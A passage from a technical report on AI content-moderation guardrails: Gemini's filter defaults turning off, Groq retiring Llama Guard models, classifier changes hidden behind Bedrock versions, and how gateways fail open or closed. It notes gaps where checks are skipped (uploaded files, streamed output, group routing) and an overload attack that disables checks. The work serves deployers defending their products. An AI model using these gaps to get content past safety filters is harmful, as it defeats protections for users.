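The researchers conclude that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. OpenAI's moderation service has a dated snapshot, which they overlook when they criticise it for offering only an alias whose underlying model may change. Detoxify, an open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

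They also object to open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard, which take their definition of harmful content from a written prompt, because people rarely keep track of changes to those prompts. Untracked changes are a bigger problem for a research field than for a single company. A deployer that saves both the model file and the prompt has a classifier that nobody else can change, but it has to pay for the servers and handle new slurs itself.

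Hartmann and colleagues have not built the system they propose or estimated its cost. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so their long list of faults is not evidence that Perspective was worse than competitors that disclosed less.

Their disagreement with Jigsaw is partly about who the service was for. Jigsaw's explanation for the closure addresses the needs of forum owners, who want sensible decisions about today's posts and may well get better ones from a general language model than from Perspective. It doesn't address the needs of researchers. A researcher who wants to know whether political debate has become ruder since 2018 needs the same measure throughout, so a newer model doesn't help.

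The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the instructions it gave data labellers, and the remaining score distributions. They think this would cost very little. They also suggest handing the project to another organisation, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. If Jigsaw released the model weights, a deployer could run the final version on its own servers and keep its old thresholds.

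## Changed defaults and retired guard models at Google, Groq and Amazon

Perspective is a standalone product, so Jigsaw had to announce its closure. Many other guardrails come with a language model or are one item in a host's catalogue, and they change when the host changes what it offers. Google stopped applying its adjustable safety filters by default when it released new versions of its Gemini models. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, shut down two guard models nine months apart. AWS lets deployers save numbered versions of a guardrail, but these keep the deployer's settings unchanged and apparently not the classifier.

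### Gemini's filters and thresholds

Developers use Google's Gemini models through the Gemini API, which can check both prompts and answers. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories that a developer can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. The filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts.

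| Setting | Ratings that the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Block most | Low, medium and high |
| Block some | Medium and high |
| Block few | High only |
| Off | None |

These names avoid the confusion over "high" in Azure's settings, but Gemini's ratings can still mislead, because they measure how likely content is to be unsafe, while Azure's measure how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is more violent. A deployer who moves from Azure to Gemini and keeps blocking at "medium" is therefore filtering by likelihood instead of severity.

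According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and developers can't disable them, even by turning off the adjustable filters.

### From "Block some" to "Off"

Before September 2024, a developer who set no thresholds got "Block some" in every category. Google advised developers to change the settings only if their application consistently needed it, so leaving them unset was a reasonable choice.

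On 24 September 2024, Google released gemini-1.5-pro-002 and gemini-1.5-flash-002. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that the filters "will not be applied by default" to these models, so that developers could choose their own configuration. The post's opening list of changes included "Updated default filter settings" below a price cut and faster replies.

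A later copy of Google's guide, from the period of Gemini 2.0, still described blocking at medium and above as the default. Further down, the same page gave the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the rest. A developer who read only the first statement would have wrongly expected the newer stable models to block content by default.

Google's adjustable safety filters are now "Off" by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google cites the models' "inherent safety", meaning that they should decline harmful requests without a separate filter. It still advises developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently needs it, almost the same advice as before September 2024. Developers who follow that advice now get no adjustable filtering.

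There is a good case for the new default. A separate filter can block a crime writer's harmless question even if the model would have handled it well, and developers who want the filter can turn it on with a few lines of code. But the change is a problem for products that relied on the old default. Their code contains no filter setting, so a reviewer could not tell from the code that the filter had stopped working.

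Setting thresholds for only some categories has also become riskier. Under the old default, the categories a developer left out stayed at "Block some", but on current models they stay off. Google's sample code sets a threshold only for hate speech, so a developer who copies it for a current model gets no adjustable filtering for harassment or sexual content.

### One character in a model name

In an invented example, a recipe site's chat assistant uses gemini-1.5-pro-001 and sets no safety thresholds. When a user types an abusive message, the filter rates it medium for harassment and the API blocks it. In October 2024 the developer upgrades to gemini-1.5-pro-002. The same message now reaches the model, which answers it.

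The developer has changed one character and sees no error. The model may still respond sensibly or refuse, but the same release weakened that protection too, since Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick advertised fewer refusals in the new models.

Some deployers did not have to change their code to get the new models. The software developer Willison (2024) wrote in *Updated production-ready Gemini models* that Google planned to move its "-latest" aliases to the new models within days. On Google Cloud, the plain name gemini-1.5-pro was also an alias, and Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* shows it pointing to the 002 model. A product that used either kind of alias and set no thresholds would have lost its filter on the day Google moved the alias.

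A deployer who specified the 001 model could keep the old default until Google retired that model on 24 May 2025, eight months after the 002 release.

Google has since gone further by redirecting model names that look permanent. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The changelog has no earlier notice of this. Both models have the filters off by default, so deployers who had set no thresholds saw no change in filtering. Deployers who had set thresholds might have seen a change if Google rates text differently for the two models.

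### The same threshold, lower ratings

One developer, ChrisMICDUP, found that explicit thresholds did not preserve the old behaviour. *Safety Settings not being applied correctly*, the developer's post on Google Cloud's forum, describes a test message containing two obscenities and a threat to kill, with every category set to "Block few". With the 001 model, the filter rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content and blocked it. With the 002 model and the same code, the filter rated it negligible for dangerous content and low for everything else, so the message went through.

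A reply in the thread said that Google does not version the adjustable filters separately from the model, so a new model can come with a changed filter. The thread does not show whether the person who replied worked for Google. If this explanation is right, the 002 release changed both parts of the blocking rule, the default threshold t and the classifier version v, and setting t by hand would restore only the threshold.

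The developer then tried "Block most" and still saw comments go through that seemed unsafe. Later results were inconsistent. The developer had reported never seeing a high rating from the new model, but a comment about banning old white men from a public pool was then blocked once, with a high rating for harassment. In production, the prompt also asked Gemini to score the comment, so the filter may have been rating more than the comment. The first comparison is better evidence because only the model name had changed, though it rests on a single message.

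Google's definitions have also changed. The older guide described hate speech as "rude, disrespectful, or profane" content, which would cover ordinary swearing. The current one describes it as content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. Google may only have corrected the wording. If the classifier changed too, "Block some" for hate speech now covers much less than it did in early 2024.

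ChrisMICDUP's solution was to also keep sending each comment to Perspective, which gave the developer's usual test phrase a toxicity score of 98.8%. That second check will stop working when Perspective closes on 31 December.

### Two retirements at Groq

Groq runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and charges developers for calls to them. Its catalogue has included Llama Guard, Meta's series of safety classifiers. Groq's *Model Deprecation* records what happened to two of them:

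| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Time to migrate | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 28 days | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 10 Feb 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | 23 days | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |

OpenAI gave users of its text-moderation models six months to migrate, and Jigsaw gave Perspective's users almost a year. A deployer who followed Groq's first recommendation had to migrate again nine months later and had less time to do it.

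When Groq retires a model, it emails affected users and keeps the model working until the shutdown date, after which calls return errors. For some models, it redirects calls to the replacement for a period before the errors begin, as it did with the chat model Llama 3.1 70B for five weeks from 20 December 2024. Deployers who missed that email got a different model first and errors later. Groq lists no such stage for the two guard models.

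The second migration was harder than the first because the replacement, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, works differently. OpenAI trained this open-weight model to classify text according to a policy that the deployer writes and includes in each request. The model reasons about whether the text breaks that policy. Groq had offered it since 29 October 2025, so deployers had four months to compare it with Llama Guard 4, but for most of that time they had no notice that they would need to.

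### When the replacement doesn't parse

Suppose a dating app checks messages with Llama Guard 4 and blocks a message if the model's reply contains the word "unsafe". In March 2026 its developer changes only the model name, to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The request now contains a message but no policy, so nothing in it defines a violation. The model might judge the message by a general idea of harm, or might answer it.

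The developer notices the odd replies and adds the sample policy from Groq's changelog. That policy labels violations 1 and safe messages 0. The app's code still checks for "unsafe", doesn't find it, and lets every message through. Each call succeeds, so the app's failure rule never applies.

Code corrected to look for a 1 would still not flag a death threat. The sample policy covers only attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, so the right label for a death threat is 0.

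Deployers write the policy themselves, so they can fix the format problem by telling the model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", as the old code expects. But the model also returns its reasoning, which could contain the word "unsafe" even when the verdict is "safe". The code should therefore read only the final answer and treat anything other than the two expected words as a failed check. A limit on reply length that suits a one-word classifier could also cut the model off before it reaches a verdict.

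Matching the old verdicts takes more work. The deployer has to describe in a policy every kind of content the app should block, and Groq recommends keeping a policy between 400 and 600 tokens. With ten categories, each gets 40 to 60 tokens, or two or three sentences including examples. The deployer could instead split the categories among several policies, but each message would then need several calls.

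Reasoning effort, which the deployer can set to low, medium or high, may also change some verdicts. A deployer who wants repeatable results should record the policy and effort level along with the model name.

Groq promoted Llama Guard 4 for its "multimodal performance", meaning it could assess images as well as text. Groq describes its recommended replacement, gpt-oss-safeguard, as a text classifier, and the closest that description comes to mentioning images is "media metadata". If the dating app had been using Llama Guard 4 to check profile photographs, gpt-oss-safeguard would not do that job.

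The new model is still an improvement for some deployers. A dating app could write a policy that allows flirting and forbids requests for money, which is closer to its real rules than a general list of harms. It could also revise the policy in an afternoon, without waiting for Meta to train a new model. However, the app's developers could predict little about the new policy's performance from their Llama Guard 4 thresholds and test results.

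### Keeping a retired model

Groq's shutdown ended only its own hosting of the models. Anyone with a copy of Llama Guard 4 can still run it on their own servers, and others can use it through another host that offers it. After OpenAI withdrew text-moderation-007, by contrast, nobody outside the company could run it.

The hardware required is modest. Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, which take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit in the memory of one large graphics processor. Llama Guard 3 needs about 16 gigabytes. The staff time to keep the server running probably costs more than the hardware, because the deployer has to deal with outages itself.

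Open weights also help a deployer who doesn't want to run the old model permanently. A former user of Llama Guard 4 can rent a server for a day, run a few thousand recent messages through the old model, and compare its verdicts with the replacement's. The results will match Groq's most closely with the same prompt and settings as before, so these are worth saving too.

### What a Bedrock version fixes

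Unlike Groq, which names its models, AWS doesn't name the classifier behind a Bedrock guardrail. The settings a deployer chooses include how strictly to filter AWS's six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The deployer edits a working draft, then saves it as a numbered version for the product to use.

AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* calls such a version a "snapshot". OpenAI uses that word for a fixed model, but the AWS page is about saving and switching between configurations. AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion*, the reference page for the command that creates a version, also describes saving a configuration. Neither page states that a version preserves the classifier.

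An update in November 2025 suggests that saving a version of a guardrail does not freeze its classifier. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, the company upgraded several filters to handle computer code better "without requiring changes to existing configurations". If versions froze the classifier, deployers would have needed to make a new version to get the upgrade. AWS also says in general terms that it updates the models behind guardrails automatically. It does not explicitly say what happened to versions saved before November, but they most likely kept their settings and got the new classifier.

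Suppose a coding assistant has used version 3 of its guardrail since October 2025, and the filter blocks answers containing the function name "kill_children" as violent. Programmers often give that name to a function that stops the child processes a program has started. After the upgrade, the filter allows those answers because it treats the name as ordinary code. It might also start blocking a slur hidden in a code comment, which it had missed before. Both changes are improvements, but the product's logs show version 3 both before and after the upgrade.

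Going back to an earlier version wouldn't reverse either change. Versions 2 and 3 both now use the upgraded classifier, so they give the same verdicts if they differ only in their refusal wording. Comparing them in AWS's test window therefore shows a deployer how the versions' settings differ but not how the filter behaved in October.

In the notation of the blocking rule, a Bedrock version fixes t and the deployer's other choices, while AWS can still change v. The version protects against a colleague editing the draft by mistake, but not against a silent update by AWS.

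### Classic and Standard

AWS does give deployers one choice that affects the classifier. In June 2025 it introduced two tiers for some guardrail policies, Classic and Standard. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) promoted Standard for its better understanding of context, including misspelt words, and its support for up to 60 languages. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* compares the two:

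| | Classic | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French and Spanish | Extensive support |
| Harmful text inside code | No specific support | Checks comments, names and quoted text |
| Attempts to extract the system's instructions | Not detected | Detected |
| Longest definition of a banned topic | 200 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Processing in other AWS regions | Not supported | Required |

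AWS left existing guardrails on the Classic tier until their owners chose to move, and describes the tiers as a way to adopt new features or stay consistent. This is better for deployers than OpenAI's same-day switch in January 2024. AWS recommends migrating less important workloads first.

A guardrail can check whether a source document supports an answer, and block answers that score too low. AWS suggests staying on Classic if a deployer tuned the thresholds for this check there and has not tested them on Standard. Standard accepts answers that summarise or reason about the source, so a threshold that blocked loose paraphrases on Classic may allow them on Standard.

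A deployer can also lose this check by migrating to the Standard tier in London. The tier is available there, but its version of the source check is not, and requests that include it fail with an error. A product that fails open would then show answers without checking them against the source.

Staying on Classic does not guarantee a fixed classifier, since AWS's description of its performance as "established" is not a commitment to keep it unchanged. AWS upgraded Standard in November 2025, so a deployer who chose that tier for its abilities in June could have had a different filter by December.

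### A version number for the classifier

Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026), a release note from 26 May, describes version numbers that, unlike Bedrock's, identify the behaviour of the guardrail itself. A deployer can name a version in each request to keep the behaviour stable. Requests that don't name one get Oracle's default.

The deployer can also look up which versions are active, deprecated or retired, and the relevant dates. Oracle's software library has a field, described in *GuardrailVersionResponse*, for the version applied to the content. A deployer who saves that field with each verdict can later tell whether a change in the block rate coincided with a new version. This is impossible if the log contains only a Bedrock version number or an OpenAI alias.

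A pinned version lasts only until Oracle retires it, so the deployer still has to migrate eventually. Oracle uses semantic versioning, in which a change to the last digit normally signals a small fix that won't break anything. But version 1.0.1 was more accurate than 1.0.0 at both moderating content and detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model). A classifier can become more accurate only by changing some of its outputs, so a deployer with tuned settings should test even an update that changes only the last digit.

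## What gateways do when a guardrail does not answer

Many deployers call guardrails through an AI gateway, software that passes requests between a product and its language models, rather than through code they write themselves. If the guardrail doesn't answer, some gateways block the request by default (failing closed) and others let it through unchecked. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, the default depends on which guardrail the deployer uses. When harmful requests are rare, failing closed refuses hundreds of harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so a deployer may want different failure rules for different features.

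### Six kinds of failure

A gateway may fail to connect to the guardrail, or may connect and then time out waiting for a reply. The service may return a server error, or reject the call because the deployer has exceeded a rate limit. The request may name a retired model. The reply may also arrive on time but in a form that the gateway can't parse.

The right response depends partly on how long the failure will last. A timeout may clear up in a second, but a call to a retired model fails until somebody changes the model name. Rate limits are most likely to cause trouble when traffic is heaviest. An attacker can also trigger them with a flood of requests, which turns off the guardrail if the product fails open on rate limits.

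LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes a connection that works with any guardrail. By default, it blocks the request after any failure. One optional setting makes an exception only when the guardrail is unreachable, and a broader one lets requests through after any error.

| Failure | Default | Open if unreachable | Open on any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | Block | Allow | Allow |
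| Timeout | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Error 502, 503 or 504 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Error 500 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Rate limit (error 429) | Block | Block | Allow |
| Retired model name (usually error 404) | Block | Block | Allow |
| Unreadable reply | Block | Block | Allow |

The third column is a reasonable compromise because it mostly allows requests during temporary faults and blocks them when the deployer has something to fix. The exception is error 500, which blocks requests even when the fault is temporary. OpenAI's new moderation model returned this error during the faults of September 2024, so a deployer whose guardrail passed it on to LiteLLM would still have refused users' requests.

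### Products that carry on by default

OpenAI's Guardrails library runs checks around calls to a language model. If a check can't run, the library continues by default and reports "tripwire_triggered=False", the same value it reports when a check finds nothing wrong. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so an application whose check uses a retired model could run unprotected for months. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead.

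The security company Mend has a similar library with the same default. According to Mend's *Error handling*, the result of a failed check also contains "execution_failed=True", so a developer can distinguish it from the result of a check that ran and found no problem. Both companies call this default "fail-safe", although it lets content through unchecked.

Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and answers for Gemini models. *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota errors. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful answer without a block signal doesn't prove that the screening ran, and recommends using Google's logs to count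 skipped checks. By contrast, Azure's unfiltered replies contain an error object.

Cisco's DefenseClaw protects coding agents, which can run commands on a developer's computer. Before an agent uses a tool, a small script called a hook sends the request to DefenseClaw's gateway for approval. Cisco's *Fail modes* gives the hook one rule for an unreachable gateway and another for an unusable reply. Both rules allow the action by default, and Cisco recommends changing them only for some deployments:

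| Deployment | Error 4xx or unreadable reply | Gateway unreachable or error 5xx |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop or build server | Allow | Allow |
| Production for one customer, best effort | Allow | Allow |
| Production for one customer, strict | Block | Allow |
| Regulated service with many customers | Block | Block |

Cisco reasons that an unusable reply probably means a misconfiguration that someone should know about, while an unreachable gateway may only be restarting. Cisco treats every 5xx error as meaning the gateway is unreachable, including error 500, which LiteLLM handles differently. A deployer who copies a policy from one product to the other could get a different result from the same fault.

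DefenseClaw also has an older failure setting for each coding agent, which defaults to "closed" but has no effect on the hooks. Someone reviewing the configuration could see "closed" there and wrongly conclude that a failed check blocks the agent.

### Defaults that changed

In 2025, TrueFoundry's gateway let requests continue by default when a guardrail check hit a timeout, network fault or 5xx error. The company's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* now describes three strategies. "Enforce" blocks requests when there is a violation or when the check itself fails. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but allows requests whose check failed, and "Audit" only logs the results.

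TrueFoundry advises deployers to start with Audit, then move to the strategy that ignores errors, and to adopt Enforce when they need strict compliance. It calls ignoring errors the "safest default" because a provider's outage won't break the application. However, ignoring errors is not the safest choice for the people the guardrail is meant to protect.

API7's gateway, AISIX, now blocks requests by default when a guardrail can't reach its service. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* records that before version 0.11.0, which the company's *Release Notes* (2026) date to 28 August, a guardrail with no failure setting let these requests through. The change affects guardrails that a deployer declares in a configuration file without that setting. Guardrails created through API7's Enterprise product already stored an explicit choice.

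Suppose an online shop with such a file upgrades AISIX in September to fix an unrelated bug. During the next moderation outage, its assistant refuses customers it would have answered in August. The shop's code and configuration haven't changed, and nobody could have noticed the new rule until a check failed. Gateway updates can therefore change what a product blocks, just as guardrail updates can.

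AISIX has also become less strict in one case. Its failure setting used to have no effect on the built-in keyword and personal-data filters, which don't call an outside service. Those filters refused messages that the gateway couldn't read. In newer versions the setting applies to them, so a filter set to fail open lets such messages through. API7 advises deployers to review filters set this way before upgrading.

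### Cloudflare's "block" and "flag"

Cloudflare's AI Gateway has its own guardrail product. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, it checks text with Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which runs on Cloudflare's Workers AI service and typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request. The deployer sets each of 13 harm categories, plus prompt injection, to "ignore", "flag" or "block".

When Workers AI doesn't respond, Cloudflare's gateway blocks the request if the deployer has set at least one category to "block". If the deployer uses only "flag", the gateway lets the request through unchecked. An earlier version of Cloudflare's guide, from 2025, mentioned only the blocking rule.

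Suppose a deployer sets child sexual exploitation to "block" and every other category to "flag". As Cloudflare describes the rule, the product then fails closed for every request, including harmless ones. If the deployer later changes that one category to "flag", the product fails open for every request.

Cloudflare warns that it may update the Llama Guard model behind its guardrail product and will reflect the change in the product, but it gives no notice period. Groq retired the same model in June 2025, so it would not be surprising if Cloudflare replaced it too.

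### One gateway, several defaults

LiteLLM's guardrail plug-ins have different defaults for when a guardrail does not answer. *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a plug-in that fails open by default, letting requests through. *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes one for a service from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which blocks requests by default. If a deployer switches from Palo Alto's service to Gray Swan's and leaves the failure setting alone, the product goes from failing closed to failing open.

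Gray Swan's plug-in waits up to 30 seconds for a reply, compared with 10 for Palo Alto's. Failing open can therefore still disrupt a product, because users may wait half a minute for an unchecked answer if the service hangs.

Gray Swan's plug-in accepts a score only if it is a number from 0 to 1. It treats a missing score as a failed check, which is safer than replacing it with 0, but the default rule still lets the request through. The test also can't catch a wrong score within that range, such as 0.02 for a death threat.

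A guardrail can have its own failure rule in addition to the gateway's. In a sample LiteLLM configuration from Fiddler, a guardrail vendor, one setting makes LiteLLM block requests if it can't reach Fiddler. A second setting covers the case where Fiddler answers but one of its internal checks has failed. If the deployer omits this setting, it defaults to "open", and Fiddler approves messages it hasn't finished checking. A deployer who configured only LiteLLM's rule might mistakenly think the product failed closed.

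The table compares the documented defaults. "Undated" means that the documentation gives no date.

| Product | Date | Default when a check fails | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, generic connection | December 2026 | Block | Two settings, for unreachable services or any error |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | 2026 | Allow | Set "fail_open" to false |
| LiteLLM with Palo Alto | Undated | Block | Set "fallback_on_error" to "allow" |
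| AISIX before 0.11.0 | Until August 2026 | Allow | Set "fail_open" to false |
| AISIX from 0.11.0 | Since August 2026 | Block | Set "fail_open" to true, with a separate setting for most output checks |
| TrueFoundry | 2025 | Allow | Not stated |
| TrueFoundry | 2026 | Depends on the strategy | Choose one of three strategies |
| Cloudflare | 2025, expanded since | Block if any category is on "block", otherwise allow | Change the categories |
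| Google Model Armor on the Agent Platform | Undated | Allow | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Undated | Allow | Turn on strict mode |
| Mend's library | Undated | Allow | Turn on strict mode |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Undated | Allow | Two settings, for unreachable gateways or unusable replies |

### Requests that no guardrail checks

A failure rule applies only when the gateway attempts a check, and gateways skip some kinds of content. TrueFoundry doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed answers, because the guardrails need the complete text and the user is already reading the beginning. Even a deployer who chooses the strict Enforce strategy has no output check when streaming is on. TrueFoundry also doesn't run guardrails on audio requests.

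How Cloudflare handles streamed answers depends on the address the developer's code calls. On the company's REST API, the guardrail checks a streamed answer and logs the result, but the user receives the answer anyway. On the gateway's own addresses, Cloudflare holds back the whole answer until it has checked it, so the product no longer streams. If a model's response links to an image, Cloudflare checks the text of the link but doesn't open the image. If Cloudflare can't identify the type of model, it checks only the prompt.

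Files can also go unscreened. Google Cloud's Model Armor integration doesn't screen prompts or answers that contain documents such as PDFs. AISIX never screens files that users upload through its Files API, even if every guardrail is set to fail closed, and its usage records don't show that the files were skipped. AISIX might therefore block a message typed into the chat but accept the same text in an uploaded file.

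Requests can also bypass a guardrail in AISIX because of how they are routed. If a deployer attaches a guardrail to a model and also places that model in a group that distributes traffic, the guardrail runs when a request names the model but not when it names the group. The deployer has to attach the guardrail to the group as well.

### Moderation scores with the answer

Developers who use OpenAI's models can get moderation scores in the same response as the answer, without a gateway. OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) date this option to 4 June. OpenAI leaves blocking to developers, so they also have to write the rule for what happens when no scores come back.

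OpenAI's JavaScript, Python and Java code examples stop with an error if either the prompt or the answer has an error in place of its scores, so a product built on them fails closed. The Ruby example only prints the results, so a developer who copies it and then shows the answer has no rule for whether to fail open or closed.

In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer raised the more basic objection that the option doesn't stop harmful input from reaching the model, which could put the developer's own OpenAI account at risk. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, recommended screening input first with the separate moderation endpoint, which takes an extra call before each answer. Another developer liked the option for products in which one model's output becomes the next model's input, because it saves a separate moderation call.

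### An outage in numbers

Suppose a chat product receives 1.5 million requests in 36 hours, about the length of OpenAI's longest moderation incident. Of these, 0.2%, or 3,000, are harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks. When the guardrail is working normally, 300 harmful requests get through.

Now suppose that 30% of the checks fail, for harmful and harmless requests alike. If the product fails open, 900 harmful requests go through unchecked. The guardrail also misses 210 of the 2,100 it checks, so 1,110 get through. If the product fails closed, only those 210 get through, but the product refuses 449,100 harmless requests. These figures leave out the harmless requests that a working guardrail would wrongly block.

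In general, let N be the number of requests, h the harmful share, r the share of harmful requests that the guardrail catches, and f the share of checks that fail. Then:

- harmful requests that pass if the product fails open: Nh(1 − r(1 − f))
- harmful requests that pass if it fails closed: Nh(1 − r)(1 − f)
- harmless requests refused if it fails closed: N(1 − h)f

The first two differ by Nhf, which is 900 here. Failing closed refuses 499 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That ratio is (1 − h)/h, so it depends only on how common harmful requests are, not on the length of the outage or the quality of the guardrail.

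On these assumptions, a deployer should fail closed if letting one harmful request through is more than 499 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The logic is the same as for choosing a threshold for a calibrated score. When no score arrives, the best available estimate of the probability that a request is harmful is the overall share of harmful requests, 0.002. If 5% of a feature's requests are harmful, the ratio falls to 19, and failing closed is much easier to justify.

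The calculation assumes that people behave as usual during the outage. Users who discover that the filter is down may send more harmful requests, which would strengthen the case for failing closed. Harmless users who get a refusal can try again, and if failures are random, 70% of those who do will succeed the second time, so a refusal inconveniences them less than the calculation suggests.

### Which rule to choose

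The main argument for failing open is that nearly all requests are harmless and the language model may refuse many of the others itself. Refusing everybody can also do harm, for example if a health assistant stops answering urgent questions. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, from tianpan.co, describes a typical incident in which the language model worked all night, but every request failed for forty minutes because the safety classifier had timed out and the code turned the timeout into a refusal.

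Failing closed makes more sense when a mistake is hard to undo, as when an agent pays a fraudster. According to the same post, failing open could be dangerous in products used by children and in healthcare services with regulatory duties. LiteLLM's stated reason for blocking by default is that a guardrail is usually a security control.

Failing closed also makes permanent faults visible. Suppose the chat product's guardrail uses a model that its host has retired. If the product fails closed, users complain within minutes. If it fails open, all 2,000 harmful requests a day get through, compared with 200 normally, until somebody notices. Failing open does limited harm when the fault is temporary. This is a good reason to treat temporary and permanent faults differently, as LiteLLM's middle setting mostly does.

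The tianpan.co post also argues that attackers can exploit products that fail closed. It cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of the requests containing them. This is weak evidence about failure rules, because the guardrail still returns a verdict of "unsafe", so a product that fails open would block those requests too. An attack that overloads the guardrail is more relevant. It can remove the check from a product that fails open or stop the service of one that fails closed.

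Whichever rule a deployer picks, somebody needs to count failed checks separately. A dashboard that shows only blocked requests could make an outage look like a surge in abuse. AISIX records both policy violations and failed checks as "blocked", but API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* describes a second label that distinguishes them. When a check fails open, AISIX records the reason, and LiteLLM's generic connection writes a critical-level log entry that can trigger an alert.

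### Retries, backups and partial refusals

A deployer doesn't have to choose between letting every unchecked request through and refusing them all. The next table applies several alternatives to the invented outage:

| Response | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests refused because checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 1,110 | 0 |
| Retry once, then fail open | 543 | 0 |
| Use a local filter that catches 50% | 660 | 0 |
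| Use a second classifier that catches 70% | 480 | 0 |
| Fail closed only for high-risk features | 510 | 44,400 |
| Retry once, then fail closed | 273 | 134,730 |
| Fail closed | 210 | 449,100 |

The rows with a retry assume that each attempt fails independently, so 9% of requests still have no score after two attempts. Real failures cluster, and if the service is down completely, retrying achieves nothing. The rows with a local filter or second classifier assume that the backup always answers, and they leave out its false alarms.

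**Retries** add delay. LiteLLM allows up to five for its generic connection and gives each one the full time limit, so a five-second limit and one retry can keep a user waiting for ten seconds. It retries only after a timeout or a lost connection, not after an HTTP error such as 500 or 503, so a deployer who wants to retry those errors needs to build that separately. Retrying after a rate limit can make the problem worse, because the extra calls may count towards the same limit.

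**A second classifier** takes more work to set up because it needs its own thresholds, and the deployer has to send users' messages to another company. It also has to be independent of the first. TrueFoundry's built-in content moderation runs on OpenAI's moderation service, so a deployer who adds it as a backup for OpenAI will probably lose both at once. Even separate classifiers can fail together if their traffic passes through the same network company, as the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 showed.

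Some services restrict which checks a deployer can combine. Google Cloud returns an error if one request specifies both a Model Armor template and Gemini's adjustable safety filters. If the deployer instead sets Model Armor's rules for the whole project, both checks run and the stricter result applies. With that setup, Gemini's filters would presumably still work when the platform skips Model Armor.

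The wording of a gateway's settings can also mislead. LiteLLM's *v1.81.12-stable.1* introduced a tool for chaining guardrails that lets a deployer choose what happens "on fail". "Fail" here seems to mean that the content failed the first check, rather than that the check failed to run. A deployer who wants a backup for outages should test whether the second guardrail takes over when the first is disconnected.

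**A local check**, the simplest being a list of banned words, avoids the outside service. Dholakia and Jaff announced built-in LiteLLM guardrails of this kind, which need no external guardrail API, in *v1.79.3-stable*. A word list is fast and needs little compute, but it would treat the football fan's "slaughter you lot" like a real threat. The tianpan.co post also suggests reusing saved verdicts for repeated prompts, which helps only if users often send the same text.

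A full local guardrail can judge context better but needs more hardware. One such product needs at least 30 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of free disk space, according to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*. The deployer must also maintain the guardrail between outages and check that it still works. If it runs on the same servers as the chat product, a fault there may stop both, in which case there are no new messages to check.

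**Refusing only high-risk requests** works well if harmful requests are concentrated in a few features. In the table's example, one feature, such as an agent that can send payments, receives 10% of the traffic and 2,000 of the 3,000 harmful requests. Failing closed for that feature alone stops 600 of the 900 unchecked harmful requests and refuses about a tenth as many harmless ones as failing closed everywhere. However, the payment feature becomes unreliable during every guardrail outage, and somebody has to review the list of high-risk features whenever the product changes.

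## How a deployer can detect a silent change

A guardrail can answer every call and still score the same text differently than it did last month. A deployer can detect this only by comparing new scores with saved ones. The simplest way is to send a control set, a fixed list of test items, to the guardrail every day.

The texts in a control set stay the same, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the service or from the deployer's own settings. The deployer could instead watch the share of live messages that the product blocks, but that share also changes with users' behaviour. For example, a football forum will block more messages on the day of a local derby, whichever version of the classifier it uses.

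Live data still helps a deployer learn what a change has done. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitoring at UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and clinicians correct them. The scribe's updates often arrive unannounced. After one update, clinicians restructured notes and cut redundant text less often, because the drafts had become more concise. But a fall in edits can also mean that clinicians have begun to trust the drafts too much. Similarly, if a forum's moderators overrule its classifier less often, the classifier may have improved or the moderators may have begun to trust it too much.

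### How many items to use

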